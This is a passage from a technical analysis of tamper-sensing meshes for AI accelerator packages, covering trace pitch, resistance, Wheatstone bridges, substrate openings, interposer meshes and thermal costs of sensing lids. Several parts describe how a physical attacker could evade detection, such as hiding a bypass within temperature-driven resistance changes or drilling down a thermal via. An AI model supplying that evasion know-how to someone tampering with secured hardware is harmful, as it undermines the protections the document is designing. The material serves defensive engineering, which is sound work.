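| Finest flexible circuit boards | 25 / 25 µm | 75 µm | 50 µm |
| Organic substrate | 9 / 12 µm | 30 µm | 20 µm |
| Organic substrate, expected | 5 / 5 µm | 15 µm | 10 µm |
| Redistribution layer | 2 / 2 µm | 6 µm | 4 µm |
| TOPPAN's target | 0.5 / 0.5 µm | 1.5 µm | 1 µm |

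An organic substrate factory could therefore make a single-layer mesh fine enough to catch a 50 µm drill, with some margin. The two-layer values would be harder to achieve. Best (2025) explains in *The Innovations Driving the Advanced Packaging Roadmap, Part 1* that organic substrates distort sideways as their resin films cure, shifting one layer relative to the next. A distortion of 10 µm hardly matters to a mesh with 100 µm traces but would undo the benefit of a second layer at 9 µm. Glass returns to its original dimensions after each heating, according to van Eisden and colleagues, so layers on a glass core should be easier to align.

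### Length, resistance and temperature

Making the mesh as fine as possible has drawbacks. A finer mesh needs a longer trace, because a trace of pitch p covering an area A has a length of A/p. On a package 70 mm square, a single trace winding back and forth across a whole face, with no openings for connections, would be 24.5 meters long with 100 µm lines and spaces (a pitch of 200 µm). With 10 µm lines and spaces, it would be 245 meters long.

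The resistance rises faster than the length, because the trace also gets narrower. For equal lines and spaces, the formula R = ρL/(wt) becomes R = ρA/(2w²t), so halving the width quadruples the resistance at the same thickness. Copper has a resistivity of about 1.72 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-meters, and its resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree Celsius near room temperature. That gives the following values for three meshes:

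| Line and space | 100 µm | 20 µm | 10 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper thickness | 15 µm | 15 µm | 10 µm |
| Trace length | 24.5 m | 122.5 m | 245 m |
| Resistance | 280 Ω | 7,000 Ω | 42,000 Ω |
| Change in resistance over 10 °C | 11 Ω | 270 Ω | 1,640 Ω |
| Length of trace with that resistance | 0.96 m | 4.8 m | 9.6 m |

Cooling the 100 µm mesh by 10 degrees lowers its resistance as much as bypassing almost a meter of trace. An accelerator's temperature changes by more than that whenever its workload starts or stops. A monitor that measured only total resistance would have to tolerate these changes in resistance, and an attacker could hide a bypass within that tolerance.

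The finer mesh makes some kinds of bypass harder to detect. Suppose an attacker connects two neighboring stretches of the trace at one edge of the package, which takes the 14 cm beyond the connection out of the circuit. This lowers the resistance of the 100 µm mesh by 0.57%, as much as cooling it by 1.5 degrees would, but lowers the resistance of the 10 µm mesh by only 0.057%, equivalent to cooling it by 0.15 degrees.

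With a larger opening, however, finer traces add soldering work but don't make the finished bypass easier to measure. An attacker who cut a window 5 mm square and reconnected every severed trace with a short wire would need 25 wires for the 100 µm mesh and 250, at a tenth of the spacing, for the 10 µm mesh. In both cases the resistance would fall by about 0.5%, assuming the wires have almost none.

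The finer mesh's higher resistance suits a monitor with little power to spare, because a sensing current of 1 microampere produces 42 millivolts across the 10 µm mesh but only 0.28 millivolts across the 100 µm mesh. The same resistance makes the finer mesh a poor match for time-domain reflectometry. If 10% of the pulse has to return from the far end of a 50-ohm line, the designer could divide the 100 µm mesh into 3 traces but would have to divide the 10 µm mesh into about 370. Capacitive sensing also becomes less sensitive to small damage as the mesh gets finer. With the same insulator, a crossing of 10 µm traces has about a hundredth of the overlap area of a 100 µm crossing and a capacitance of roughly 0.3 femtofarads. Immler and colleagues' circuit has a target resolution of 1 femtofarad, so it could not detect the loss of a single 10 µm crossing.

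Current can also leak between neighboring traces. The IBM patent *Tamper resistant card enclosure with improved intrusion detection circuit* (Cesana and Zavatti, 2005) describes how leakage through the resin lowers the measured resistance and causes false alarms, especially when the resin is hot. According to the patent, the leakage depends on the distance between the traces, their length, the resin's resistivity and the voltage between neighbors. Shrinking the mesh from 100 µm to 10 µm makes the trace ten times longer and the gaps ten times narrower, which increases leakage about 10,000 times relative to the current in the trace. Copper in a good insulator could probably tolerate this, because at a resin resistivity of 10¹² ohm-meters the error in the measured resistance would be around a thousandth of a percent. IBM had a harder problem because it made its traces from a poorly conducting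 material that X-rays pass through and chose a resin to match, which limited how well the resin could insulate.

Lines of about 15 to 25 µm look like a reasonable compromise for catching drills. Finer lines would catch smaller holes but are more likely to have manufacturing defects.

### Several loops, compared with each other

Dividing the mesh into shorter loops makes each bypass a larger fraction of what the monitor measures. If a designer split the 100 µm mesh into 16 loops, one for each input on Thales' sensor, each loop would be 1.5 meters long and have a resistance of about 18 ohms. A 10-degree temperature change would then change a loop's resistance by as much as 6 cm of trace would, instead of 96 cm.

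The monitor can remove most of the remaining error by measuring resistance ratios. If two loops with resistances R₁ and R₂ are in series across a voltage V, the voltage at the point between them is V·R₂/(R₁ + R₂). This voltage stays the same when both loops warm by the same amount, because R₁ and R₂ grow by the same factor, but it changes if an attacker shortens one loop. A Wheatstone bridge compares the midpoint voltages of two such pairs, and its output is zero when they are equal. The instrument maker DwyerOmega recommends the circuit for strain gauges, which have to detect tiny changes in resistance despite temperature fluctuations.

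Inventors have applied the bridge to meshes in several ways. One patent listed by RPX, a patent-data company, claims four independent mesh circuits, one in each leg of the bridge. Cesana and Zavatti use twelve wires of equal resistance, which run side by side around the whole enclosure and divide the supply voltage into four equal steps. The monitor measures the voltage at two points, which should be at three quarters and one quarter of the supply, and a broken or shorted wire changes these voltages. To limit leakage, the arrangement also keeps the voltage between neighboring wires to at most a quarter of the supply. Wires that follow the same route should also warm together, which would keep both measured voltages steady, though their patent discusses heat only as a cause of leakage.

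The ratio's accuracy depends on how close the two loops are in temperature. If neighboring loops in the 16-loop mesh differ by half a degree, the error is equivalent to about 3 mm of trace. In a 10 µm mesh with 16 loops, the same difference would produce an error of 3 cm, and the designer would need 160 loops to bring it back to 3 mm. Like the differential capacitance readings, a ratio misses damage that changes both loops equally, so the monitor should also check each loop's resistance against a wider limit.

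Immler and colleagues tested a similar method on their capacitive covers. They put one measuring board and three covers through temperatures from −20 to 60 °C and subtracted each group's average from its readings. For a representative group, the remaining drift was less than 1.7 femtofarads, compared with a typical variation between readings of about 30 femtofarads. To tolerate even this drift, they had to use wider intervals when converting the readings into a key, which reduced the randomness from 5.2 to about 4.2 bits per reading, or from roughly 665 to 534 bits for the whole cover.

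In an accelerator, loops over a compute die and over the cooler memory beside it could differ by tens of degrees, far more than the half degree assumed above. The designer could avoid this difference by running both traces of a pair side by side along the same path, as IBM did with its twelve wires. The monitor could also compare the mesh readings with those from the temperature sensors already on the dies. *Security system for detecting tampering and thermal side channel attacks* describes a mesh monitor that detects temperature changes as well as cuts and shorts, so the mesh's sensitivity to temperature could help reveal an attacker who heats or freezes the package.

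## Can a mesh be built into the package substrate?

The package substrate already consists of patterned copper layers, so a factory could make a mesh there with much the same equipment it uses for ordinary wiring. The main obstacle is the number of power, ground and signal connections that run through the substrate from the circuit board to the dies, because a mesh across their path needs an opening for each one.

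### How a factory builds a substrate

An organic substrate starts with a core, a stiff sheet of glass fiber and resin with copper on both faces. The factory drills holes through the core mechanically and plates them with copper to connect the two faces. It then adds build-up layers on both sides. For each layer, it laminates a resin film over the existing copper, drills vias through the film with a laser, and plates copper into the vias and onto the film to form the next wiring pattern.

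The core helps keep the package flat. According to van Eisden and colleagues, small packages can do without one, but GPU packages generally need thick cores. Mechanical drills make holes at least about 100 µm wide, roughly twice the width of a laser-drilled via.

Kyocera (2024), a Japanese substrate maker, lists up to 10 build-up layers on each side of the core for volume production between 2023 and 2027, and up to 14 for samples. Its volume packages grow to 120 mm square over the same period. Kyocera specifies its finest wiring only under the dies and for lengths up to 3 mm. A mesh needs many meters of unbroken trace, which is another reason to choose lines of 15 to 25 µm.

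### Choosing a layer

The best place for a mesh is probably just above the solder balls. The lowest copper layer holds the pads for the balls, so the mesh would go one layer up, with nearly all the wiring above it. The connections through that layer are still about as far apart as the balls, typically around a millimeter. Right under the dies, Kyocera's solder bumps are only 110 to 130 µm apart, and the openings for them would leave almost no room for the mesh's traces.

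A mesh would need its own layer to cover the whole package. The sensing traces could instead run through a power plane, a nearly solid sheet of copper that distributes current, but the monitor circuit would not detect a hole in the copper between the traces. Adding enough traces to close those gaps would leave too little copper to distribute current. A shared layer could still guard a few sensitive wires.

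A trace around the edge of each build-up layer would guard against entry from the side. With copper 15 µm thick and 30 µm of resin between layers, a horizontal drill 60 µm wide would be certain to cut at least one trace. The core has no internal wiring, so the designer would have to use a row of plated holes there, joined at alternate ends into one zigzag. If the holes were 100 µm wide with 100 µm gaps, a 300 µm drill would cut through at least one. A second, offset row would reduce that drill width to 200 µm. Each row around a 70 mm package would need about 1,400 holes.

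Drilling in through the side of the core looks unattractive anyway, because the drill would have to travel perhaps 10 mm to get under the dies and would reach only power connections and signals that leave the package. The edge is lightly used, though, so a border of sensing traces would take little space from other wiring.

### IBM's embedded sensors

IBM has patented several ways to put a mesh inside a circuit board. One motive was to avoid potting the electronics in resin, which can warp the board as it cures, according to *IBM Invention Uses PCB Layers to Protect Encryption Codes*, a Circuits Assembly report on an early patent. *Circuit boards and electronic packages with embedded tamper-respondent sensor* (Brodsky, Dragone and colleagues, 2019) adds that wrapping a mesh around the whole enclosure makes a device hard to test and the parts of a defective one hard to recover.

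The patent's design protects a volume partly inside the board and partly above it. Two stacked meshes, called mats, form the floor. Above them, two rings of traces, called frames, run around the volume and close its sides. A metal cover with its own mesh fits into a groove in the top of the board. The mats extend outward past the groove, so an attacker who tried to slip in under the cover would have to get around the mats, the frames and the lower edge of the cover's mesh.

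Most of the patent's detail concerns weak points where traces begin and end. Brodsky and colleagues divide each mat into zones, each with its own traces, and place the boundaries differently in the two mats so that no seam runs through both. Wiring between the mats shifts the vias sideways so that a straight hole can't follow them through both layers. The traces in each frame overlap where they meet, and one frame is rotated 180 degrees so that the two frames' contacts lie on opposite sides. In one example, 30 zones in each mat and 4 in each frame give 68 circuits, which the monitor can connect into Wheatstone bridges in any combination.

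The patent recommends nickel-phosphorus for the traces because solder and conductive glue bond to it poorly, which makes the mesh harder to bypass. The factory laminates a sheet of nickel-phosphorus under copper, etches both into the trace pattern, and then removes the copper everywhere except at the contacts. Nickel-phosphorus is a much poorer conductor than copper, so the mesh would need many circuits with short traces instead of a few with long ones.

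The lower mat has no openings. Signals enter the board from the side, between the two mats, then pass up through the upper mat. For high-speed signals, Brodsky and colleagues suggest ground planes above and below the incoming wires. This layout works for an encryption card, which needs relatively little power.

An accelerator could not get its power this way. Suppose 1,500 amperes entered around the edge of the protected area through one copper plane 15 µm thick and spread evenly towards the middle. The plane's sheet resistance (the resistance of a square piece of any size) would be R = 1.15 milliohms. The voltage at the center would fall by about 0.14 volts (IR/4π), and the plane would give off about 100 watts of heat (I²R/8π). The ground plane that carries the current back would double both figures, so the processor would lose about a third of its 0.8-volt supply. Five pairs of planes would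 still waste about 40 watts.

Power therefore has to come up through the mesh. A later IBM patent application, *Multi Chip Hardware Security Module* (2023), describes a package with a sensing lid and a substrate that contains sensing circuits separate from its ordinary wiring. It lists HBM among the package's possible contents. Neither this application nor the earlier document reports a test of a finished device.

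### The size of the openings

On a 1 mm grid, a substrate 70 mm square has room for 4,900 solder balls. Real packages have similar densities. AMD's VU37P, a reconfigurable chip with HBM, has 2,892 connections according to its part number, which would fit on a 1 mm grid in a package about 55 mm wide. At the same spacing, AMD's MI300X would have room for about 5,500 balls, and the largest package Kyocera makes in volume would have room for 14,400.

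Layers never line up exactly, so a via needs a wider copper pad on each layer it passes through, plus a gap to insulate the pad from the mesh. With 30 µm of extra copper and a 20 µm gap on each side, a 50 µm laser-drilled via needs a 150 µm opening, and a 100 µm hole through the core needs a 200 µm opening. As with any gap in a mesh, the limit is the width of the opening plus two trace widths. With 20 µm traces, that is 190 µm for the laser-drilled via and 240 µm for the hole through the core. Without openings, the limit for one layer would be 60 µm, by Immler and colleagues' 3w rule.

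The openings are each 200 µm across, much wider than the traces, but all 4,900 cover only about 3% of the substrate. The 800 µm between neighboring openings leaves room for 20 traces, each 20 µm wide and 20 µm apart, so a long trace could wind between the connections fairly easily.

Drilling through an opening would destroy the connection inside it. Breaking a signal connection could cause an error that reveals the attack, but the processor would probably keep working after losing one power connection. If 2,000 balls supply current and another 2,000 return it, losing one supply ball raises the current in the others by an average of only 0.05%. Designers may also put several vias above one power ball, which would require a larger opening.

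A second mesh could cover the openings in the first if each connection moved sideways between them. The lower mesh would have its openings directly above the balls. Short copper strips in the next layer up would carry each connection half a millimeter to one side, where it would pass through the upper mesh. A straight hole through an opening in the lower mesh would then hit unbroken traces in the upper one, which would bring the limit back to 60 µm.

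| Mesh just above the solder balls, 20 µm lines and spaces | Hole certain to cut a trace |
|---|---|
| One layer, no connections through it | 60 µm |
| One layer, 150 µm openings | 190 µm |
| One layer, 200 µm openings | 240 µm |
| Two layers, openings half a millimeter apart | 60 µm |

Tilting the drill would not help much. The nearest 200 µm openings in the two meshes would be 300 µm apart horizontally, edge to edge, and perhaps 60 µm apart vertically, so even a very thin straight drill would have to tilt almost 80 degrees to pass through both. An attacker could instead enter through the lower opening, stop, and work sideways, but would then have to cut through copper strips in a space narrower than a human hair.

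### Getting 1,500 amperes through two meshes

A 1,200-watt package that runs at 0.8 volts draws 1,500 amperes. Future packages will probably draw more. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports supply voltages of about 0.6 to 0.8 volts and projections of 2,000 amperes or more by 2028.

The sideways step adds resistance to every connection. If 2,000 balls supply the current and 2,000 return it, each carries 0.75 amperes. A copper strip half a millimeter long, 0.4 mm wide and 15 µm thick has a resistance of 1.4 milliohms. The voltage loss is about 1 millivolt each way, and the strips together waste about 3 watts. Zahner and colleagues give a usual tolerance of 5 to 10% around the supply voltage, which is 40 to 80 millivolts here, so the package could tolerate this loss.

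Rapid changes in current are a separate problem, because a conductor's inductance opposes them. Zahner and colleagues report a rise of 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more when a GPU goes from idle to full load. Keeping the resulting voltage drop under 40 millivolts would require a supply path with an inductance below 20 picohenries. By a common rule of thumb, a thin conductor has about 1 nanohenry per millimeter, so 2,000 pairs of half-millimeter strips in parallel would add about 0.5 picohenries. Capacitors inside the package, above the mesh, would supply the fastest part of the current in any case.

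These figures assume that the current is spread over the whole substrate, at an average of 0.3 amperes per square millimeter. Processor designers are moving towards a more concentrated supply. Today the voltage regulators usually sit beside the package, and current flows sideways through the board to reach it. Zahner and colleagues' simulations show that moving a regulator from 50 mm away to directly below the die cuts the loop inductance by nearly half. They also cite projections of 3 amperes per square millimeter, ten times the average used here. If the same 1,500 amperes came through a tenth of the area, the strips would waste about 32 watts and lower the voltage by about 21 millivolts, a quarter to a half of the tolerance. The designer would need thicker copper or a shorter sideways step under the compute dies, and a shorter step would leave less overlap between the two meshes where an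 attacker is most likely to drill.

By contrast, if the package contained voltage regulators that accepted 6 volts, it would need 200 amperes instead of 1,500, and far fewer balls would have to carry power. Intel plans to put voltage regulators in its silicon bridges and embed capacitors in the substrate's core, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. A mesh below the core would enclose both.

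### Extra layers, warping and noise

Each of the two meshes needs its own layer, and the sideways steps need a third layer between them. That middle layer could still distribute some power, so it might replace an existing plane. Every structure on Kyocera's roadmap has the same number of build-up layers on both sides of the core, since an uneven stack tends to bend. Adding two mesh layers to the underside would therefore require two more on top, so a substrate with 10 layers per side would grow to 12. In 2024 Kyocera listed 12 layers per side only for samples. The added layers would also raise the price.

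The designer could instead give up two existing planes, which would increase resistance in the remaining ones. This might be the only option for an accelerator that already uses every layer its supplier can make.

The substrate could still warp even with the same number of layers on each side of the core. A mesh with equal lines and spaces is half copper, whereas a plane is almost all copper, so the layers opposite the mesh would need a similar amount of metal to expand at the same rate. Converge Digest's *Kyocera Unveils Multilayer Ceramic Core Substrate for Advanced ASIC Packaging* reports that Kyocera is offering a stiffer ceramic core to reduce warping. Glass cores are also stiffer than organic ones, and their holes can be closer together, which would allow a finer fence around the edge. But as of 2026, the industry was still validating glass substrates and building a supply chain for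 them, according to the trade publication I-Connect007.

The mesh would also pick up electrical noise from the power planes. In a mesh with 20 µm lines, split into 16 loops of about 440 ohms each and placed 30 µm from a power plane, each loop would form a capacitor of roughly 150 picofarads with the plane. If the supply voltage varied by 40 millivolts at 10 kHz, it could add as much as about 0.16 millivolts of noise to the loop. A sensing current of 1 microampere produces only 0.44 millivolts across the loop, so the noise would hide small changes in resistance.

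This noise is fairly simple to deal with. Most of it comes from the accelerator while it is running, when it has plenty of power for the monitor. Raising the sensing current to 100 microamperes would produce a 44-millivolt signal. The monitor could also average many readings, and a bridge would cancel noise that reached both of its loops equally. When the accelerator is off, the monitor could return to a small current to save its battery.

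Capacitive sensing would be harder to fit into the substrate. Immler and colleagues' cover has a grounded shield on each side of its electrodes, so an equivalent mesh in a substrate would need at least four layers, and thousands of connections would have to pass through all of them. Some existing ground planes might double as shields, but measuring resistance still seems the better choice for the substrate, at least for a first attempt.

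### Sensing traces in the interposer

A mesh near the solder balls protects the dies from attack from below, but it does not stop an attacker from coming in from above to reach the interposer links between the compute dies and the HBM. *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-die packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, warns that such links are generally easier to probe than wires buried inside a single die.

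Interposer factories can make traces fine enough for a tamper-sensing mesh. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes Hedwig, a silicon interposer that connects the compute dies of the Occamy processor to HBM2E memory, which is two generations old. Hedwig's memory wires are 2.5 µm wide, repeat every 4.1 µm and are less than 4.9 mm long, with ground shields in alternate layers. A single-layer mesh with the same trace width and spacing would always detect a hole 6.6 µm wide.

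The narrow gap between a compute die and its memory is the easiest place to reach the wires from above and to put a mesh. *PlaceIT* (2025) gives a spacing of 30 to 60 µm for the microbumps that join dies to an interposer, so a mesh under the dies would be full of openings. The gap has no bumps, so a mesh there could be unbroken. A strip 1 mm wide and 10 mm long would hold about 2.4 meters of trace at Hedwig's dimensions. If the copper were 1 µm thick, its resistance would be about 17,000 ohms, which a simple monitor could easily measure.

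The monitor circuit would usually have to be in one of the dies, because an ordinary interposer contains no transistors. Two microbumps per loop would be enough to connect the mesh to it. Active interposers do have transistors, but *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025) notes that they add cost and complexity and can cause heat problems. Active silicon bridges may be cheaper because they are small, and they would still cover the links most worth protecting. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel plans to make bridges with active circuits.

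A mesh above the memory wires would add some capacitance to them, which could blur the signals. Intel's simulations suggest the signals have some margin. SemiAnalysis reports that in these simulations, a receiver on a link to upcoming HBM4E memory could read each bit reliably for about 67% of its duration at 12 gigabits per second, and for more than 60% at speeds up to 16. Intel did not include a mesh, so the mesh's effect is unknown. A ground shield between the mesh and the wires would limit it.

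Inventors have also proposed using the vertical connections as sensors. *Continuity Check Monitoring for Microchip Exploitation Detection* (2010), a patent application, describes an electrical path through a chip's own connections, including the vias through its silicon. The designer can choose the path at random. IBM's *Multi-layer stack with embedded tamper-detect protection* encloses a whole stack of dies, with meshes in the top and bottom dies and a fence of vias running vertically through the edges of the dies between them. The vias are 10 to 25 µm wide and 20 to 30 µm apart, and solder bumps of 25 to 30 µm join them from die to die. With 25 µm vias and 25 µm gaps, the fence would be certain to detect a 75 µm drill entering from the side.

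An HBM stack has the right shape for this fence, but the memory manufacturer would have to redesign every die in it. Vashistha and colleagues identify the same difficulty with their own proposal, a security circuit that regularly measures the resistance of vias and interposer traces and compares it with stored values. The sensors have to be part of the original design because a company that buys finished dies can hardly change them.

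*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) presents a method that needs no sensing traces. It uses one die to look for changes in the interposer and neighboring dies through their shared power network. Some circuits on the die draw current at a series of frequencies, while others measure the tiny changes in delay that the resulting voltage ripples cause. Together, these readings form a fingerprint of the network's impedance. The paper tests the method on AMD's VU37P, which has three logic dies and HBM on a silicon interposer.

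Monfared and colleagues imitated tampering by comparing two versions of a design, one using 129 of the interposer's links and the other 133, with 1,000 measurements of each. The fingerprints of the two versions differed by more than the usual statistical threshold, while repeated measurements of the same version agreed. This is encouraging for a change of only four links, but they did not cut or probe any wires, and reconfiguring the chip also alters the circuits at the ends of the links, which may explain some of the difference. During normal work, changes in an accelerator's load would probably mask such small differences. The method might serve as a check at startup, before heavy computation begins, alongside a mesh that detects tampering the rest of the time.

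## Can a mesh be built into the lid and stiffener ring without blocking heat?

A mesh in the substrate would protect the package from below, but an attacker coming from above reaches the lid first. Heat is the main difficulty with putting a mesh in the lid. Power enters the package through separate connections with room for traces between them, whereas heat leaves across the whole back of each compute die. The resins that insulate a mesh conduct heat about a thousandth as well as copper.

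### IBM's sensing lid

The closest published design is IBM's *Multi Chip Hardware Security Module*, which is intended to fit an HSM into a single package instead of a plug-in card. An ordinary metal lid carries away heat and keeps the package from cracking during installation or warping in use, but it contains no sensing circuit. The IBM design replaces it with a lid built like a package substrate, from layers of epoxy, fiberglass-reinforced plastic or polyimide with copper patterns between them.

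The lid consists of a square frame, called the lid ring, and a cover that sits on top of it. The ring stands on the edge of the substrate, where a stiffener ring would otherwise go. It has to be at least as tall as the tallest component, or the cover would rest on that component and not join the ring properly. The patent also describes a one-piece lid with a cavity for the components and a foot around the rim.

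Thin copper traces run through the substrate, the ring and the cover and form a continuous circuit around the components, which can include processors and HBM. In one version the cover has at least two layers of traces. The vias between layers are staggered, as in IBM's embedded sensors for circuit boards. A conductive adhesive carries the circuit from the substrate into the ring, and very small vias or a sintered metal joint carry it into the cover. If the circuit is damaged, the module alters or destroys the data stored inside.

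The design adds solid copper planes on the top and bottom of the cover, with larger vias between them, to carry heat out. A thermal interface material, a soft layer that fills gaps between surfaces, connects the components to the lower plane. A heat sink or cold plate (a metal block with coolant flowing through it) sits on the upper plane. The sensing traces are usually in the middle layers, though the patent allows them near the top or bottom.

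One of the patent's claims puts the thermal vias in the outer layers and the sensing vias in the inner layers, but the patent doesn't explain how heat would cross the inner layers. It gives no via size, via spacing or layer thickness, and it reports no measurements of temperature or attack resistance. It states only that the designer must balance heat conduction against tamper detection and ease of manufacture. That balance is much easier to achieve in an HSM, because a card powered only by a standard PCIe slot can draw at most 75 watts.

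### How many degrees a layer costs

If heat flows straight up through a flat layer, the temperature difference across the layer is

ΔT = Pt/(kA),

where P is the power, t the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Assuming that the B200's 1,200 watts all leave through 1,600 mm² of silicon, 1 mm of copper (k ≈ 400 watts per meter-kelvin) costs about 2 degrees. A layer of plain resin only 0.1 mm thick (k ≈ 0.4) would cost about 190 degrees, which rules it out.

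Copper vias solve most of this problem. Vias 100 µm wide that repeat every 200 µm in both directions fill about a fifth of the area. The layer then conducts heat about a fifth as well as solid copper, and the same 0.1 mm adds only about 1 degree.

Accelerators in 2026 produce considerably more heat. NVIDIA's Rubin has about the same area, with two dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts AMD's MI455X at around 1,700 watts and says Rubin's power has reportedly risen from the 1,800 watts first announced to 2,300. The Rubin figure comes from an unofficial source, but a later Tom's Hardware article, *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*, gives a similar maximum of 2,400 watts. At 2,300 watts,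 every temperature difference is 1.9 times as large as at 1,200.

| Layer between the dies and the cooler | At 1,200 W | At 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|
| Solid copper, 1 mm | 1.9 °C | 3.6 °C |
| Plain resin, 0.1 mm | 190 °C | 360 °C |
| Resin, 0.1 mm, with 100 µm vias every 200 µm | 1.0 °C | 1.8 °C |
| The same vias every 300 µm | 2.1 °C | 4.1 °C |
| The same vias every 400 µm | 3.7 °C | 7.2 °C |
| Alumina ceramic, 0.5 mm | 15 °C | 29 °C |
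| Silicon, 0.5 mm | 3.4 °C | 6.5 °C |
| Aluminum nitride ceramic, 0.5 mm | 2.2 °C | 4.2 °C |

These values are approximate. Some of the heat comes from the memory and other dies, so the table overstates the average for the compute dies, but the busiest parts of a die produce more heat than the average. Heat also has to travel sideways to reach a via. With copper planes 30 µm thick and vias every 300 µm, this would add roughly a degree on each side of the layer at 2,300 watts.

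A few degrees matter because Rubin's dies can already reach 95 °C or more. The August article reports a projection by Frore Systems that cooling Rubin by 10 degrees could increase its output of text by around 15%. If the relationship is roughly linear, each extra degree reduces output by about 1.5%. The projection may overstate the gain, because Frore sells cold plates and based it on a thermal model. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically regard a cost increase of 1 to 2% as a significant burden, or 5% if a regulation required the enclosure. By these estimates, a sensing layer that made the dies 4 degrees hotter would reduce output by about 6%, which would be too great a burden unless the data center compensated with colder water.

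The figures are also a reason to avoid an all-laminate lid like IBM's. A laminate cover 1 mm thick with vias every 200 µm would add about 18 degrees on Rubin, compared with only 2.4 on an HSM that spread 75 watts over 400 mm². A thin sensing film bonded to a solid copper lid looks more practical for an accelerator.

### Fitting a mesh between the vias

The table's pattern of 100 µm vias placed every 200 µm leaves almost no room for a mesh. As in the substrate, each via needs a copper pad and an insulating gap, so its opening in the sensing layer is about 200 µm wide and neighboring openings would touch. A factory could leave out the pads and align the layers more tightly, but spacing the vias further apart would be safer.

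At a 300 µm pitch, three traces with 20 µm lines and spaces fit between two rows of openings. The pattern needs about 18,000 vias over the compute dies, several times the number of solder balls under a 70 mm package. The traces would run straight between the rows, leaving bands 200 µm wide with no traces. A hole would have to be 240 µm wide, the width of a band plus two traces, to be certain to cut a trace.

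These openings are more useful to an attacker than the ones in the substrate. Drilling through a solder ball's opening destroys an electrical connection, but a thermal via carries only heat. So an attacker could drill straight down a via to the back of a compute die, and the monitor circuit would measure no change.

A second sensing layer, with its vias shifted by half the spacing in both directions, would cover much of the first layer's bare bands. Strips 50 µm wide would still have no trace in either layer, and the limit would fall to 90 µm. The heat would then have to travel sideways through a copper plane between the two layers, which would add about 3 degrees at 2,300 watts if the plane were 30 µm thick. With two 50 µm resin layers, the total rise would be about 7 degrees, which by Frore's estimate would reduce the accelerator's output by a tenth. Vias every 400 µm would lower the limit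 to about 65 µm but double the temperature rise.

The two sensing layers would be about 5 degrees apart at full load, because heat flows through them. Matching traces in the two layers would then differ in resistance by about 2%, so a monitor that compares traces in a Wheatstone bridge should pair traces in the same layer.

The heat problem is limited to the area over the dies. Rubin's compute dies would cover only about 30% of a package as large as AMD's MI300X. If the HBM gave off a fifth as much heat per unit of area as the compute dies, its temperature would rise by about 1.4 degrees with vias every 400 µm. The mesh could be unbroken around the edge of the lid, where there is little heat to remove.

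A lid that spreads heat sideways, such as a vapor chamber, would also help. In a vapor chamber, a liquid evaporates over the hot dies and condenses across the rest of a flat, sealed cavity. If the chamber spread Rubin's heat evenly over 55 cm², two staggered sensing layers on top of it would add about 2 degrees instead of 7. *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) lists vapor chambers as one of two cooling methods for the next version of Rubin, so manufacturers may be making such lids anyway.

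### Ceramic and silicon lids

Some insulators conduct heat well enough that the mesh would need no thermal vias. *Method and structure for implementing secure multichip modules for encryption applications* (Farooq, Fasano and colleagues, 2007) describes IBM's earlier design for a secure package, which uses ceramic for both the substrate and the lid. Its traces are 50 µm wide and repeat every 150 to 200 µm, with an adjacent layer shifted to cover the gaps. The traces in a second pair of layers run at right angles to those in the first. One pair would be certain to detect holes of 125 to 150 µm, depending on the spacing.

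Farooq and colleagues suggest alumina for the lid but don't discuss cooling. Half a millimeter of alumina would make Rubin run 29 degrees hotter. The same thickness of aluminum nitride, which conducts heat about seven times better, would add only about 4 degrees. That is close to the increase from a resin film with vias every 300 µm, and the ceramic mesh would have no openings.

Silicon is another candidate and would allow much finer traces. *Die Package Having Security Features* (George, Kehl and colleagues, 2022) describes a package made from a base, a ring frame and a lid, all of which can be silicon. A chip factory could put a mesh with lines of a few micrometers on such a lid. The traces would need a film of silicon dioxide for insulation, and each micrometer of oxide would add about a degree at 2,300 watts. A silicon plate 0.2 mm thick with 2 µm of oxide would add just under 5 degrees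 in total. Even micrometer-scale holes would probably break a trace.

Ceramic and silicon are hard to substitute for copper because they are brittle, and a cold plate has to press firmly against the package to cool it. If the designer kept the copper lid and put the ceramic or silicon plate underneath, the heat would have to cross a second layer of thermal interface material. A 50 µm layer of thermal paste with a conductivity of 5 watts per meter-kelvin would add about 14 degrees, more than the plate itself. Solder might reduce this to 1 or 2 degrees, but it tolerates less mismatch in how much the parts expand. Manufacturers already have trouble with the existing interface. Wccftech relays reports that the standard Rubin's indium-graphite material was unstable and that NVIDIA is switching to ordinary graphite.

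### Keeping the ordinary metal lid

A designer could avoid the heat problem by leaving the copper lid as it is and putting the mesh only in a ring around it. The ring could be built like the substrate's edge. With stacked traces, a ring 1 mm tall would need about 22 layers. Two offset rows of plated holes would be simpler but could miss drills narrower than 200 µm.

Laminate is about a fifth as stiff as copper, so a ring made entirely of laminate might not keep the package flat. Bending stiffness grows with the cube of thickness, so a laminate part has to be about 1.7 times as thick as the copper part it replaces to match its stiffness. Keeping a metal stiffener ring and putting a narrow sensing ring inside it would probably work better.

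This arrangement would detect an attempt to pry off the lid or enter from the side, but not a hole drilled through the copper. The dies in an accelerator usually face down, so the hole would lead to the back of the silicon. A package with a sensing ring would therefore also need something to protect the back of the die.

The patent *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (Klum, Fairchild and colleagues, 2015) describes a sensing shield that covers more of the surface. The shield sits over a circuit board and has an opening about the size of the hottest chip. A projection on the heat sink passes through the opening and touches the chip, with thermal interface material between them. The shield can be sensitive enough to detect a touch, and it sits within 5 mm of the chip, which leaves little room to reach in around the heat sink.

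Pressure and light sensors on the board trigger erasure of the keys if someone lifts the shield. The inventors attach the shield to the housing, so opening the housing also erases the keys. This gives some protection to components the shield doesn't cover.

The arrangement suits a board with one hot chip and secrets elsewhere. In an accelerator, the opening would be over the compute dies, which most need protection. Only the metal projection would cover them, so someone could drill through it without touching the shield. The shield could still guard the HBM and the gaps between dies, where the memory wires run, if the cooler had a separate projection for each die. But technicians sometimes need to remove a cold plate to clean or replace it, and a monitor that treated removal as tampering would disable a working accelerator.

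### The seam between the ring and the substrate

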